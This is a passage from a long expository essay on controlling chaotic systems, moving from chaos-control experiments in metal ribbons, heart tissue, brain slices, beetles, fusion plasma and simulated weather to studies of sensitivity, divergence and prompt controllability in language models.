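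A fair test of an emulation would therefore compare its differences from the original with the original's variability. If a person could face the same situation twice from the same state, noise would make the two responses differ somewhat. An emulation whose responses differed from the person's by no more than that would be as good as possible. Nobody can run this test exactly, but researchers can approximate it by repeating a stimulus and comparing the spread of responses, as the mouse studies do.

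Emulations are still far from this standard, for reasons that may have little to do with chaos. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. AI Impacts noted in 2023 that nobody had produced a simulation that behaves like the worm, and blamed this partly on a lack of funding. The map also doesn't show how strong each connection is or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Without that information, even a network with no chaos would be hard to reproduce.

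## Laboratory attempts to control chaotic and networked systems

A system that amplifies small disturbances, as brains and turbulent air do, should also amplify small corrections. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott and Spano (1995) call it a paradox that chaotic systems can be controlled with tiny perturbations because of the same sensitivity that rules out long-range prediction. Since 1990, researchers have tried to control metal, chemicals, heart tissue, brain tissue and insects this way.

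### The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke

A chaotic system never settles into repetition, but it keeps passing close to repeating motions called unstable periodic orbits. A system exactly on such an orbit would follow it forever, while one slightly off it moves further away with every cycle. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many of these orbits. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) proposed choosing one and holding the system on it.

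The experimenter first records the system and finds its orbits by looking for moments when it nearly repeats itself. This doesn't require the system's equations. The experimenter chooses the most useful orbit, then measures how fast the system leaves it and how far the orbit shifts when an adjustable parameter, such as a voltage, changes slightly. The experimenter then waits, because a chaotic system eventually comes close to each of its orbits. When it approaches the chosen one, a small change in the parameter steers it back toward that orbit. The experimenter measures again and calculates a new correction for the next cycle.

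Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate this with the logistic map, a one-line equation in which each value of x determines the next:

x_{n+1} = r x_n(1 − x_n)

With r at 3.8, the values are chaotic. The simplest unstable orbit is a single value, x = 0.7368, which the equation turns into itself. Close to this value, an error e in x and a small change Δr in the parameter give a new error of about

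e_{n+1} ≈ −1.8e_n + 0.194Δr

To make the new error zero, the experimenter sets Δr to 9.3 times the present error. If x is too high by 0.001, the experimenter raises r by 0.0093, about a quarter of one per cent, and the error falls to about 0.000008.

Without a correction, the error would grow by a factor of 1.8 at each step. After five steps, it would be about 19 times as large, and r would have to change by nearly 5 per cent. After ten, the error would be about 350 times as large, and no small change in r could remove it. Corrections must therefore come early if they are to be small. They must also continue, because each one leaves a small error, noise adds more, and the orbit remains unstable. By the data-rate theorem, the controller needs at least log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, of new information per step.

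When the state has more than one variable, the system usually approaches the orbit from some directions and leaves it in others. Weiss, Garfinkel and colleagues (1994), in *Chaos and Chaos Control in Biology*, compare this to balancing a ball on a saddle. The ball rolls towards the middle if it is on the saddle's centreline, but otherwise it rolls off towards the stirrups. The controller therefore only has to keep the ball near the centreline, either by nudging the ball or by moving the saddle. Changing a parameter of the system corresponds to moving the saddle.

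Smaller corrections mean a longer wait, because the system must come closer to the orbit before they are strong enough. In the logistic map, limiting the corrections to a tenth of their size makes the average wait ten times as long. Ott and colleagues derived a general formula for systems with one unstable and one stable direction. The average wait is proportional to δ^(−γ), where δ is the largest correction allowed and

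γ = 1 + ½ ln|λ_u| / ln(1/|λ_s|)

Each cycle multiplies errors by λ_u in the unstable direction, where they grow, and by λ_s in the stable direction, where they shrink. Ott and colleagues tested the formula on the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables, for which λ_u is about −1.92 and λ_s about 0.16. These values give γ ≈ 1.18, so making the corrections a tenth as large makes the wait 15 times as long. Simulations from 128 random starting states broadly followed this rule.

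In a laboratory experiment reported in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) showed that small perturbations can also bring a chaotic system to a chosen state quickly. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, such targeting can be orders of magnitude faster than waiting for the system to reach that state on its own.

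Noise also limits the method. If it can push the system farther from the orbit in one cycle than the largest allowed adjustment can correct, the system escapes and moves chaotically, and the controller has to capture it again. The method still works if such escapes are rare.

Ott and colleagues saw chaos as an advantage for engineers, who could make one chaotic machine do several jobs by switching between its orbits. Small nudges to a machine that runs in a regular cycle can only alter that cycle slightly. The researchers also speculated that brains might need chaos for similar flexibility. But their method can only hold a system in orbits it already has, not bring it to any chosen state.

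### A metal ribbon, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart

William Ditto and colleagues first used the method on a real system in late 1990, as Boccaletti and colleagues describe. They clamped one end of a thin, 10 cm metal ribbon whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field. A field that oscillated 0.85 times a second made the ribbon sway chaotically. A sensor measured the ribbon's position once per cycle, and a computer adjusted the steady part of the field. With adjustments of at most 9 per cent, they kept the ribbon in a regular motion for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours. They could also make it repeat its motion every two cycles.

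Researchers later controlled chaos in other physical systems. Controlling an electronic circuit took perturbations of about 0.5 per cent for simple orbits but about 10 per cent for complicated ones, and the larger perturbations visibly distorted the orbits. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, in which chemical concentrations rise and fall, a controller kept the oscillations regular for about half an hour at a time.

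Heart tissue was harder to control because experimenters could not change any of its parameters fast enough. *Controlling Cardiac Chaos* (Garfinkel, 1992) reports how Alan Garfinkel and three colleagues instead shifted the state of the tissue directly. They kept part of the wall between the two main chambers of a rabbit's heart alive in the laboratory and gave it a toxic dose of ouabain, a heart drug. The tissue began to beat by itself, at first regularly, then in repeating patterns of long and short intervals. In about 85 per cent of cases, the beating became completely irregular.

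A computer monitored the beats for 5 to 60 seconds to locate an unstable orbit, here a constant interval between beats. When the intervals came close to this value and the next one was going to be too long, the computer triggered a beat early with an electric pulse. It could shorten an interval but could not reliably lengthen one.

The irregular beating became periodic in 8 of 11 attempts. The intervals usually repeated in a pattern of three and never became constant. The irregular beating returned when the researchers switched the control off. On average, the computer triggered no more than one beat in three, so it wasn't simply driving the heart. Pulses at a steady 75 per minute, close to the average rate during control, had no effect. The irregular phase lasted at most several minutes before the tissue stopped beating for good, which limited how long the researchers could control it. Garfinkel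 and his colleagues cautioned that they had not established whether this drug-induced arrhythmia was relevant to human patients.

### The same technique on noise

Two years later, Schiff, Jerger and Duong (1994), in *Controlling chaos in the brain*, applied the heart technique to slices of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. A potassium-rich fluid made the neurons fire in bursts, somewhat as they do between epileptic seizures. The technique made the intervals between bursts more regular, and a reversed version, which pushed the system away from the orbit, made them less regular. These results raised hopes of breaking up seizures with a few well-timed pulses.

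In *Controlling Neuronal Noise Using Chaos Control*, Christini and Collins (1995) then tried the technique on a system they knew was not chaotic. They simulated a neuron that fires every 0.761 seconds and added weak random noise. The neuron has no unstable periodic orbits, yet its intervals passed the test for chaos that Schiff and colleagues had used. By chance, some sequences of intervals seemed to approach a fixed value and then move away from it exponentially. Such sequences were no more common than in a shuffled copy of the same data.

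The control technique worked about as well on this neuron as it had on the brain slices, and so did the reversed version. The technique also worked on a series of random intervals with a mean of 0.761 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.02 seconds, in which no interval affects the next.

Christini and Collins found that the technique mostly removed the intervals longer than its target. A pacemaker that fires whenever an interval reaches a set limit does much the same thing without using chaos theory. For the random series, capping every interval at the mean would alone reduce the standard deviation from 20 to about 12 milliseconds, and capping them at 0.741 seconds would reduce it to about 5. This fits their observation that control worked better with shorter targets.

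So successful control doesn't show that a system is chaotic, which removes one of the main reasons for thinking the brain slices were. It also weakens the case for chaos in the rabbit heart, where the computer could again only shorten intervals. The failure of steady pacing in the heart doesn't show chaos either, because steady pacing also did worse than the chaos technique in the noisy model neuron. Garfinkel's team still had some evidence that Christini and Collins did not address, since the heart tissue passed through increasingly complicated regular rhythms before it became irregular, as many systems do on the way to chaos. The objection is weaker against the ribbon experiment, in which the field could change in either direction and the experimenters held two different orbits.

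Christini and Collins did not dispute that the control worked. They pointed out that doctors might not need to determine whether a rhythm is chaotic or noisy before trying to regulate it.

Later results in brain slices were less encouraging, though. Slutzky, Cvitanovic and Mogul (2003), in *Manipulating Epileptiform Bursting in the Rat Hippocampus Using Chaos Control*, used an improved method that continually updated its estimate of the orbit. It achieved tight control only for brief stretches and needed frequent stimulation. To find out why, they repeatedly forced the slice onto the supposed orbit, then onto an arbitrary state, and compared how far it moved afterwards. The results suggested that the orbits were real, but that noise was strong and the slice kept changing, so an estimate of the orbit soon went out of date.

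Simpler feedback that doesn't involve looking for unstable orbits may work as well. In *Adaptive Electric Field Control of Epileptic Seizures*, Gluckman, Nguyen and colleagues (2001) continuously recorded activity in hippocampal slices and adjusted an electric field in proportion to it. They reported that this appeared able to reduce seizure-like events for a sustained period.

A whole heart in fibrillation is harder to control than a small piece of tissue because different regions behave irregularly at the same time. *Control of Spatio-temporal Chaos in the Heart*, a page from a Max Planck research group, explains that controlling this kind of chaos requires many control sites. Current defibrillators instead use a strong shock to stop the chaotic waves everywhere at once. A public defibrillator delivers about 1,000 volts and 30 amperes for 12 milliseconds, or about 360 joules.

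### Beetles, fusion plasma and simulated weather

In 2001, Robert Desharnais and colleagues reported that they had controlled outbreaks in laboratory populations of flour beetles, using a tested model they had helped to establish. They calculated the combinations of larvae, pupae and adults at which adding a few adults would dampen the population's chaotic swings. In some cultures, they added adults only when the population was at one of these combinations, and in others only when it was not. They left a third group of cultures alone.

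The additions at sensitive moments kept beetle numbers well below the peaks in the other two groups. Adding beetles at other times didn't have this effect, so the timing mattered. The researchers only wanted smaller outbreaks, which was an easier aim than holding an exact orbit. Doing the same with a wild pest would require an equally good model and frequent counts.

Fusion researchers have controlled a much larger system, the plasma in a tokamak. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes it unstable, so a slight drift up or down grows until the plasma hits the wall. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator, by trial and error, to prevent this. They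 then used it on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, where it read magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

The network held the plasma in several different shapes, and for 200 milliseconds it kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once. Engineers had controlled tokamaks with hand-designed feedback for decades, but it was new for one learning method to produce controllers for so many shapes. The high rate of correction matters more than long forecasts. If a drift grew by a factor of 2.7 every millisecond, for example, it would grow by only about 10 per cent between corrections. The controller also regulates only the plasma's overall position, shape and current, which are a small part of its state, and does not control the turbulence inside.

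Some plasma instabilities have to be predicted further in advance. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues reported tests on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego with a neural network that forecast tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A second network adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the forecast risk low. This method combines prediction with feedback, and it only has to forecast far enough ahead for the adjustments to take effect.

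This form of weather control has so far been tried only in simulations. Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun (2022) used Lorenz's three equations to represent the weather, with the heating set to a level at which the convection rolls reverse direction at irregular times, and tried to prevent the reversals. The controller's observations of the simulated weather contained errors, so it ran an ensemble of forecasts, as weather services do. When some forecasts contained a reversal, it nudged the simulated weather towards those that didn't.

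When the forecasts extended far enough ahead, nudges smaller than 3 per cent of the observation error were enough. An observer could not have detected such a nudge at the time, but chaos amplified it until it changed the outcome. In 2023 Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard used a similar procedure to reduce the number of extreme events in 100-year runs of the Lorenz 96 model with 40 variables.

These simulations are a long way from steering a storm. The controller had an exact model and could change the variables directly, whereas real forecasts come from imperfect models and nobody can directly adjust the wind over a region. Steering a storm would also require predicting which nudge leads to the better outcome, and forecasters can't do that for particular weather events more than about two weeks ahead. A nudge would still change the weather after that, but nobody could know how.

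### Testing network control theory on nervous systems

The theory of driver nodes, which none of these experiments used, had its most direct biological test in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In 2017 Gang Yan and colleagues, including Albert-László Barabási, treated the map of the worm's neural connections as a linear control system, with inputs at the neurons that sense touch and outputs at the muscles. They calculated how many muscles the inputs could control independently, removed one type of neuron from the model, and calculated again. If the number fell, they predicted that the worm needed that type of neuron to move normally.

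The method identified 12 classes of neurons. Earlier experiments had linked most of them to movement, but nobody knew what one neuron, PDB, did. When the researchers destroyed PDB with a laser in real worms, the worms' large body bends lost part of their usual bias towards one side, as predicted. The theory also predicted that, within a single class of neurons, destroying DD04 or DD05 would affect movement but destroying DD02 or DD03 would not, and the experimental results matched.

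These predictions were about real worms, and the calculations gave much the same answers when the team removed or rewired some connections. The experiments tested which neurons matter for movement, but did not involve steering a worm. In the model, which neurons matter depends largely on how many separate routes connect the touch neurons to the muscles, so a simpler theory about routes might have made the same predictions. The result therefore supports the theory more as a way to find important neurons than as a way to control a nervous system.

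The evidence is weaker for human brains. Shi Gu and colleagues (2015) used scans of the nerve fibres between 234 brain regions to build a linear model that represents each region's activity as a single number. They claimed that an input to one region could in theory control the whole network, though with great difficulty. They also claimed that strongly connected regions, many of them active when people rest, would move the brain easily into nearby states, while weakly connected regions involved in deliberate control would help it reach difficult ones.

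Chengyi Tu and colleagues (2018) disputed both claims after analysing five data sets. They found no statistically reliable evidence that any single region could control the network. Random networks with no resemblance to a brain showed the same relationship between a region's connections and its supposed role.

Fabio Pasqualetti, Shi Gu and Danielle Bassett defended the original work in 2019. They and the work's critics were partly answering different questions about control from one region. In theory, almost any choice of connection strengths makes such a network controllable from one region, but rounding can keep a computer from confirming this. Gu and colleagues had themselves found that the smallest eigenvalue of the controllability Gramian was around 10⁻²³. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it can't reliably distinguish such an eigenvalue from zero. An eigenvalue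 that small also means that moving the model one unit in the hardest direction would take a control energy of around 10²³, so no one could control a brain this way, whichever side is right about the mathematics.

The objection about random networks seems more damaging to the claims about what particular regions do. The measure that Gu and colleagues used for easy movement is the sum of the Gramian's diagonal entries. If A is the symmetric table of connection strengths, then for an input to region i this sum equals

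1 + (A²)ᵢᵢ + (A⁴)ᵢᵢ + …

and the term (A²)ᵢᵢ is the sum of the squares of that region's connection strengths. A strongly connected region therefore tends to score highly in any network, whether or not it is a brain. The scores may still be useful for comparing people, but they don't show that the brain uses these regions as controllers. Gu and colleagues didn't stimulate anyone's brain to check, and their linear model leaves out the chaos, noise and thresholds that shape real neural activity.

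### What researchers have controlled, and for how long

| System | Real or simulated | Goal | Duration of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic ribbon | Real | Regular motion | About 64 hours |
| Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction | Real | Regular oscillation | About half an hour |
| Fusion plasma in TCV | Real | Chosen position, shape and current | Up to a few seconds |
| Flour beetles | Real, in the laboratory | Smaller outbreaks | Several generations |
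| Rabbit heart tissue | Real, outside the body | Regular beating | Minutes at most |
| Rat hippocampal slices | Real, outside the body | Regular bursts | Brief stretches of tight control |
| Lorenz's equations as weather | Simulated | No reversals | As long as the simulation ran |

The durations of these experiments are hard to compare. A TCV experiment can last only about three seconds because the machine heats up, but the controller makes up to 30,000 corrections in that time. The heart experiments had limited time because the tissue was dying. The clearest contrast is between the ribbon and the brain slices, where researchers used related methods and had similar goals. Ditto's team could keep the ribbon's surroundings nearly constant for days and correct its motion in either direction, so one estimate of the orbit stayed accurate. In the slices, the orbit seemed to drift, so it might have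 moved by the time a computer had collected enough bursts to locate it.

These experiments also had narrower goals than controllability theory, which concerns bringing every part of a system to a chosen value. The ribbon and heart teams used motions that already occurred in their systems, the beetle team wanted only to avoid high peaks, and the plasma controllers regulated a few large-scale quantities. For goals like these, a controller needs measurements of only a few variables and a model that is accurate for a short time. Making a brain have one particular thought would require measurements of far more variables and a model that stays accurate for far longer.

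## Experiments on AI systems as many-part systems

A researcher with full access to an artificial neural network can read every number in it, whereas no instrument can record every neuron in a human brain. A language model has billions of interacting parts, and researchers can copy it, change one part and observe the effect. Meteorologists can do this only with a simulation of the weather.

### Layers, training and text

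A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect each other. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes three processes in which such a model applies a rule repeatedly, so researchers can study each process as a dynamical system.

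When the model reads a text, its state is a list of numbers for each token. These numbers pass through between 6 and about 100 layers in sequence, and each layer adds a correction to them. During training, the state is all the model's weights, and each step changes them slightly to reduce the model's errors on some examples. When the model writes, the state is all the text so far. The model chooses a token, adds it to the text and reads the longer text to choose the next one.

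Farid points out that the comparison with physical systems is imperfect. A few dozen layers are too few to calculate a long-run average like the Lyapunov exponent, so researchers measure the growth of small differences over a limited number of steps. The data and the size of the steps change during training. Because the text keeps growing, the model never returns to an earlier state during generation, although the most recent tokens can repeat.

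Even a researcher who can see every number in a model usually has to run it to find out what it will write. Repeating a run exactly also takes care, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its steps. If a computer keeps only seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 when it adds the 1 first, and to 1 when it does the subtraction first. Graphics processors may group their sums differently depending on how many requests they are handling.

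In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the same request 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. When the team changed the software so that the sums in the model's calculations always ran in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In this case, the limit on predicting the text was practical, and engineers could remove it.

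### One changed weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, ran twin experiments on training. They trained a 20-layer network to sort small pictures into ten classes, copied it at a chosen point in training and slightly altered the copy's weights. They then trained both networks to the end on the same pictures in the same order, so any further difference between the two had to come from the alteration.

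Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a different network. Kwok and colleagues blended the weights of the networks trained with and without the change, in various proportions, and tested the blends. If two networks have found nearly the same solution, a blend works about as well as either one, but these blends made far more errors. Two networks can also have the same solution with their neurons in a different order. Reordering the neurons didn't help, so the networks had probably learned to classify pictures in different ways.

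This sensitivity faded quickly. The same alterations had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training, and by the halfway point only very large ones, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, still mattered. A chaotic system, by contrast, stays sensitive for as long as it runs. Wider, shallower networks and a gentler start to training reduced the initial sensitivity but didn't remove it.

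Despite the paper's title, this isn't chaos in the strict sense. The distance between the two sets of weights didn't grow exponentially. The distance also followed nearly the same curve for large and small alterations. Under simple exponential growth, an alteration a hundred times smaller would produce a distance a hundred times smaller until the growth levelled off. Kwok and colleagues leave open what causes the divergence.

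Farid measured the growth rate directly in a much smaller case, a language model with a single block of layers. Near a point where the error is lowest, one training step turns a distance e from that point into

e_{t+1} = (1 − ηc)e_t

where η is the step size and c is the curvature of the error. If ηc is above 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, and training ought to fail. In practice the curvature adjusts itself, and training hovers near the threshold. In 26 such runs, small differences grew by at most 1.9 per cent every two steps, and in some they shrank slightly. Even at the fastest rate, the Lyapunov time is about 106 steps, so this training was weakly chaotic at most. Whether a run would work at all was sometimes harder to foresee. In one series, training failed at a step size of 1.68 but succeeded at 2.47.

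Developers often train a finished model further on a narrower task, which is called fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues found that finished networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. But in two of the five language tasks they tried with the model MultiBERT, the version with the most initial training was the most sensitive to small alterations.

### Steady averages and erratic abilities

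The networks in these pairs reached similar accuracy. An engineer can therefore predict how well a network will score without being able to predict its weights, just as scientists can predict the climate decades ahead but not the weather on a particular day.

For language models, such predictions extend to models that nobody has built yet. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a model's average error in predicting the next token falls as a power of its number of weights N:

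L ∝ N^(−0.076)

Multiplying the number of weights by ten therefore lowers the error by about 16 per cent, if training data and computing power aren't in short supply. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted the final average error of its model GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

Particular abilities are less regular. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of a sum's answer right. If its accuracy per token rises from 50 to 70 and then to 90 per cent, its chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1 to 3 and then to 35 per cent. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the underlying improvement is steady. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind. Farid accepts that this explains only part of the effect. A forecaster who tracked accuracy per token could have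 predicted the jump in this example, but a finer score doesn't always help. OpenAI also described a task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 did much better, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have got the direction wrong.

Abilities can also differ between models of the same size with the same training data. In 2019 Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random choices made during fine-tuning. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. They then tested the versions on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The standard scores gave almost no indication of this variation,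 and only a test of the particular ability could reveal it.

### Small differences inside the model

Once a model is trained, its weights stay fixed, but small differences in its input can grow or shrink as they pass through its layers. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tracked such differences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights that reasons step by step before it answers. The differences grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last ones. In each layer, attention, through which each token draws on earlier ones, and one other operation tended to amplify the differences. Another operation, which rescales the numbers to a standard size, counteracted the growth.

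Farid found that training increases the sensitivity of single layers much more than that of the whole stack. In Pythia-160M, a small model with public records of its training, the average growth rate in a layer's most sensitive direction, after allowing for the general growth of the numbers, rose from 0.59 to 2.17. The rate for the whole stack, which includes that general growth, rose only from 0.45 to 0.58 per layer, because successive layers usually stretch different directions most. Over 12 layers, a rate of 0.58 still multiplies a difference in the most sensitive direction about a thousandfold, but the growth ends at the last layer.

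Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied input changes so small that rounding affects them, and found three size ranges. The smallest changes disappear in the rounding, and the output stays identical to the last digit. Slightly larger ones survive, and rounding errors then amplify them by roughly the same factor whatever their direction. For still larger changes, the amplification depends on direction, as the network's equations predict.

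In one experiment, researchers changed the inputs of two models in tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the change in the input. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 prompts from each of two collections, the mean ratio was 3.8 million for one collection and 8.8 million for the other. For GPT-OSS-20B, with 10 prompts from each, the means were about 680,000 and 260,000. But the median was zero in all four cases. The output stayed the same at most steps and occasionally jumped, and even a small jump gives an enormous ratio when the step is tiny.

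These figures are weak evidence about whether the model would write anything different. In the same tests, the average gap between the scores of the two leading tokens hardly changed. To find changes in the choice of token, Islam and colleagues adjusted the input for "The capital of France is" until two tokens were almost tied, then tested a grid of about 40,000 points around it. The top token differed between neighbouring points 15 to 16 per cent of the time, with no smooth boundary between the two tokens. Rounding can therefore change what a model writes, but mainly when the leading tokens are nearly tied. A long answer contains hundreds of token choices, so a few of them are likely to be near-ties.

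### When two chains of reasoning separate

Jaca and colleagues also changed the numbers that represent a prompt by a few ten-thousandths and let the model reason from the original and the changed version, always taking the most probable token. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two texts it produced were identical at first, while the hidden difference between them stayed small or shrank. Then the model chose a different token in one of them, and the texts soon had little in common.

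Attention carries the difference forward. When each token could draw only on itself, the texts never separated. They separated almost at once with very short attention windows, and later with very long ones. At some sizes in between, they never separated because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before any token changed, leaving the model to work from identical texts.

This behaviour is clearly sensitive, but sensitivity alone doesn't make it chaotic in the strict sense. The Lyapunov exponent applies to vanishingly small differences, and two different texts must differ by at least one token. Jaca and colleagues saw jumps instead of smooth exponential growth, which they say prevents a robust estimate of the exponent. Farid writes that nobody has measured the exponent for text generation, though he considers the divergence of nearby texts to have been measured. Both statements can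 be true, because seeing two texts diverge doesn't establish an average rate of growth.

The remaining evidence in *Chaos in reason* is indirect. The model's internal states recur in patterns resembling those of Lorenz's equations, and they seem to occupy far fewer dimensions than they could. Similar tests have misled researchers before, as when Christini and Collins found apparent signs of chaos in a simulated neuron that was only noisy. The experiments on text also used just one small model.

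Some models do the opposite of a chaotic system and settle into repetition. Farid gave 40 prompts to each of two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and always took the most probable token. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a repeating loop of 4 to 53 tokens, after which the rest of the text was trivial to predict.

The best evidence for strict chaos comes from a form of generation that language models don't normally use. According to Farid, a 2026 study by Jones fed back a weighted average of all the possible next tokens instead of choosing one. This makes the process continuous, so small differences are possible. With some settings the system repeated itself, and with others nearby paths separated exponentially.

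Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, go further and derive a maximum useful length for a chain of reasoning:

N* ≈ (1/2λ) ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

Here λ is the growth rate of errors per step, σ² is the random error each step adds, and Ψ is the total error the reasoning can tolerate. If λ is 0.1, σ² is 0.01 and Ψ is 1, the limit is about 16 steps. Reducing the random error tenfold raises the limit only to 27, because it depends on a logarithm, as in the horizon formula.

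Li and colleagues assume in their formula that λ is positive, and they estimate it from how widely the model spreads its attention, without measuring how errors grow. They also assume that a slight change in one step leads to only a slight change in the next, which is hard to reconcile with the sudden jumps that Jaca and colleagues observed. They report that several models become less accurate when their reasoning gets too long, but this can happen without chaos. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, only 37 per cent of 100-step chains avoid one, even if no mistake grows.

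### What a prompt can make a model write

People usually control a language model through its prompt. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Aman Bhargava and colleagues tested how much control this gives. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten extra tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most probable continuation. When the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage, they succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time. In some cases, four or fewer extra tokens made one of the least likely continuations the most likely. A low probability under one prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce an output under another. These results cover only one token at a time, though, and depend on a computer search for the right prompt.

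*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) examines what people can achieve with ordinary requests. Its method samples many conversations and records which outcomes occur. If an outcome has a probability of at least p, the chance of missing it in m conversations is at most (1 − p)^m. With N possible outcomes, the chance of missing at least one such outcome is at most N(1 − p)^m. For ten possible outcomes and a p of 5 per cent, 104 conversations are enough to find, with 95 per cent confidence, every outcome that has at least that probability. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the model works.

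In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. Another program scored each story, and the user's next message gave the model the score and the requested level. They counted a level as controllable if at least 90 per cent of starting conversations could lead to a story within 0.1 of it.

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
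| Formality, no examples in the prompt | SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B | Not fully controllable within five turns |
| Formality, five examples in the prompt | Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B | Fully controllable by the fifth turn |
| Formality, five examples in the prompt | SmolLM3-3B | Not fully controllable |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Gemma3-4B | Almost exactly as requested |
| Picture with 0 to 20 objects | FLUX-s, the best image model | Typical error of 3.5 objects |
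| Colour saturation of a picture | Image models | Not controllable |

Full controllability in this sense means only that the model can produce every level of formality in response to some request. It doesn't require a request for 0.3 to produce 0.3. With five examples, Qwen3-4B also came close to the requested levels, with a typical error of 0.09. Without examples, even a Qwen model with 14 billion weights missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels picked at random.

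Feedback helped less than one might expect. The models often overcorrected, following a story that was too formal with one that was too casual. Overshooting is a common control problem when the strength of the system's response is unknown. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, five examples in a single request worked better than five rounds of feedback.

These results are consistent with the 97 per cent figure. Cheng and colleagues call an outcome unreachable when it is rare with the kinds of request they sampled. They had checked by hand that some prompt could produce even the extreme levels of formality. A search program may find a string of tokens that no user would think of typing. Controllability also improved with size among the Qwen models, so failures in models this small are weak evidence about the largest systems.

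### Correcting a model while it writes

Repetition loops provide a simple test of feedback control. A setting called the temperature, T, determines how often a model picks a less probable token. If the repeated token's score leads that of a single rival by Δ, the chance of leaving the loop at that point is

1/(1 + e^(Δ/T))

Farid found that GPT-2 becomes less likely to leave a loop the longer it repeats itself. The smallest logit lead of the most likely token over the runner-up grew from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth. At a temperature of 0.5, this lowers the chance of leaving the loop at that point from about one in three to less than one in a hundred.

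Farid tried three controllers on GPT-2. The first raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop. This reduced the share of texts with exact loops from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the texts were still repetitive. The second went back to the start of the loop and chose the tokens again. It removed all exact loops, but 91 per cent of the texts were still repetitive. The third continually adjusted the temperature, and between 21 and 83 per cent of its texts were coherent, depending on the version. With the temperature fixed at 0.8, 82 per cent were coherent. Farid's explanation is that all three controllers change how the model picks tokens, but leave the repetitive text that causes the problem in its context.

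When Li and colleagues' controller, Halo, estimates that the accumulated error has passed a threshold, it has the model summarise its reasoning so far, deletes the original steps and has the model continue from the question and the summary. Halo scored 76.4 per cent on RULER, a test that involves long texts, about three times the score of a rival method that also adapts the length of its reasoning. This supports resetting the text as a way to control a model, but it isn't strong evidence for the theory behind Halo, since a shorter, cleaner text might help for other reasons.

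Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In activation steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the signals in one layer to push the output towards, say, a more polite style. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect varied widely between inputs and went in the wrong direction on some of them. GenCtrl's sampling method could measure how reliably such adjustments work, but Cheng and colleagues mainly tested prompts.

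### Groups of models

Language models that read each other's output form a larger system. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had models play a naming game in pairs. Both players chose a name from a list and scored if they chose the same one, and each remembered only its own recent rounds. Whole groups settled on one name, although no player could see the whole group. Some groups favoured particular names even though the models showed no such preference individually, so testing a model alone would have missed this bias. A large enough minority that always used a different name could overturn the convention, and the size needed depended on the model.

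In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied cooperation over several generations of agents. Each agent could give up resources so that another received twice as much, and the most successful agents passed their strategies on. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which cooperated more than groups of GPT-4o. Groups of the same model also reached different levels of cooperation in different runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggested that sensitivity to initial conditions could explain this, but chance also affected the agents' choices throughout each run. Running two copies of a group with the same random choices, but with a single message changed in one copy, would separate the two explanations.

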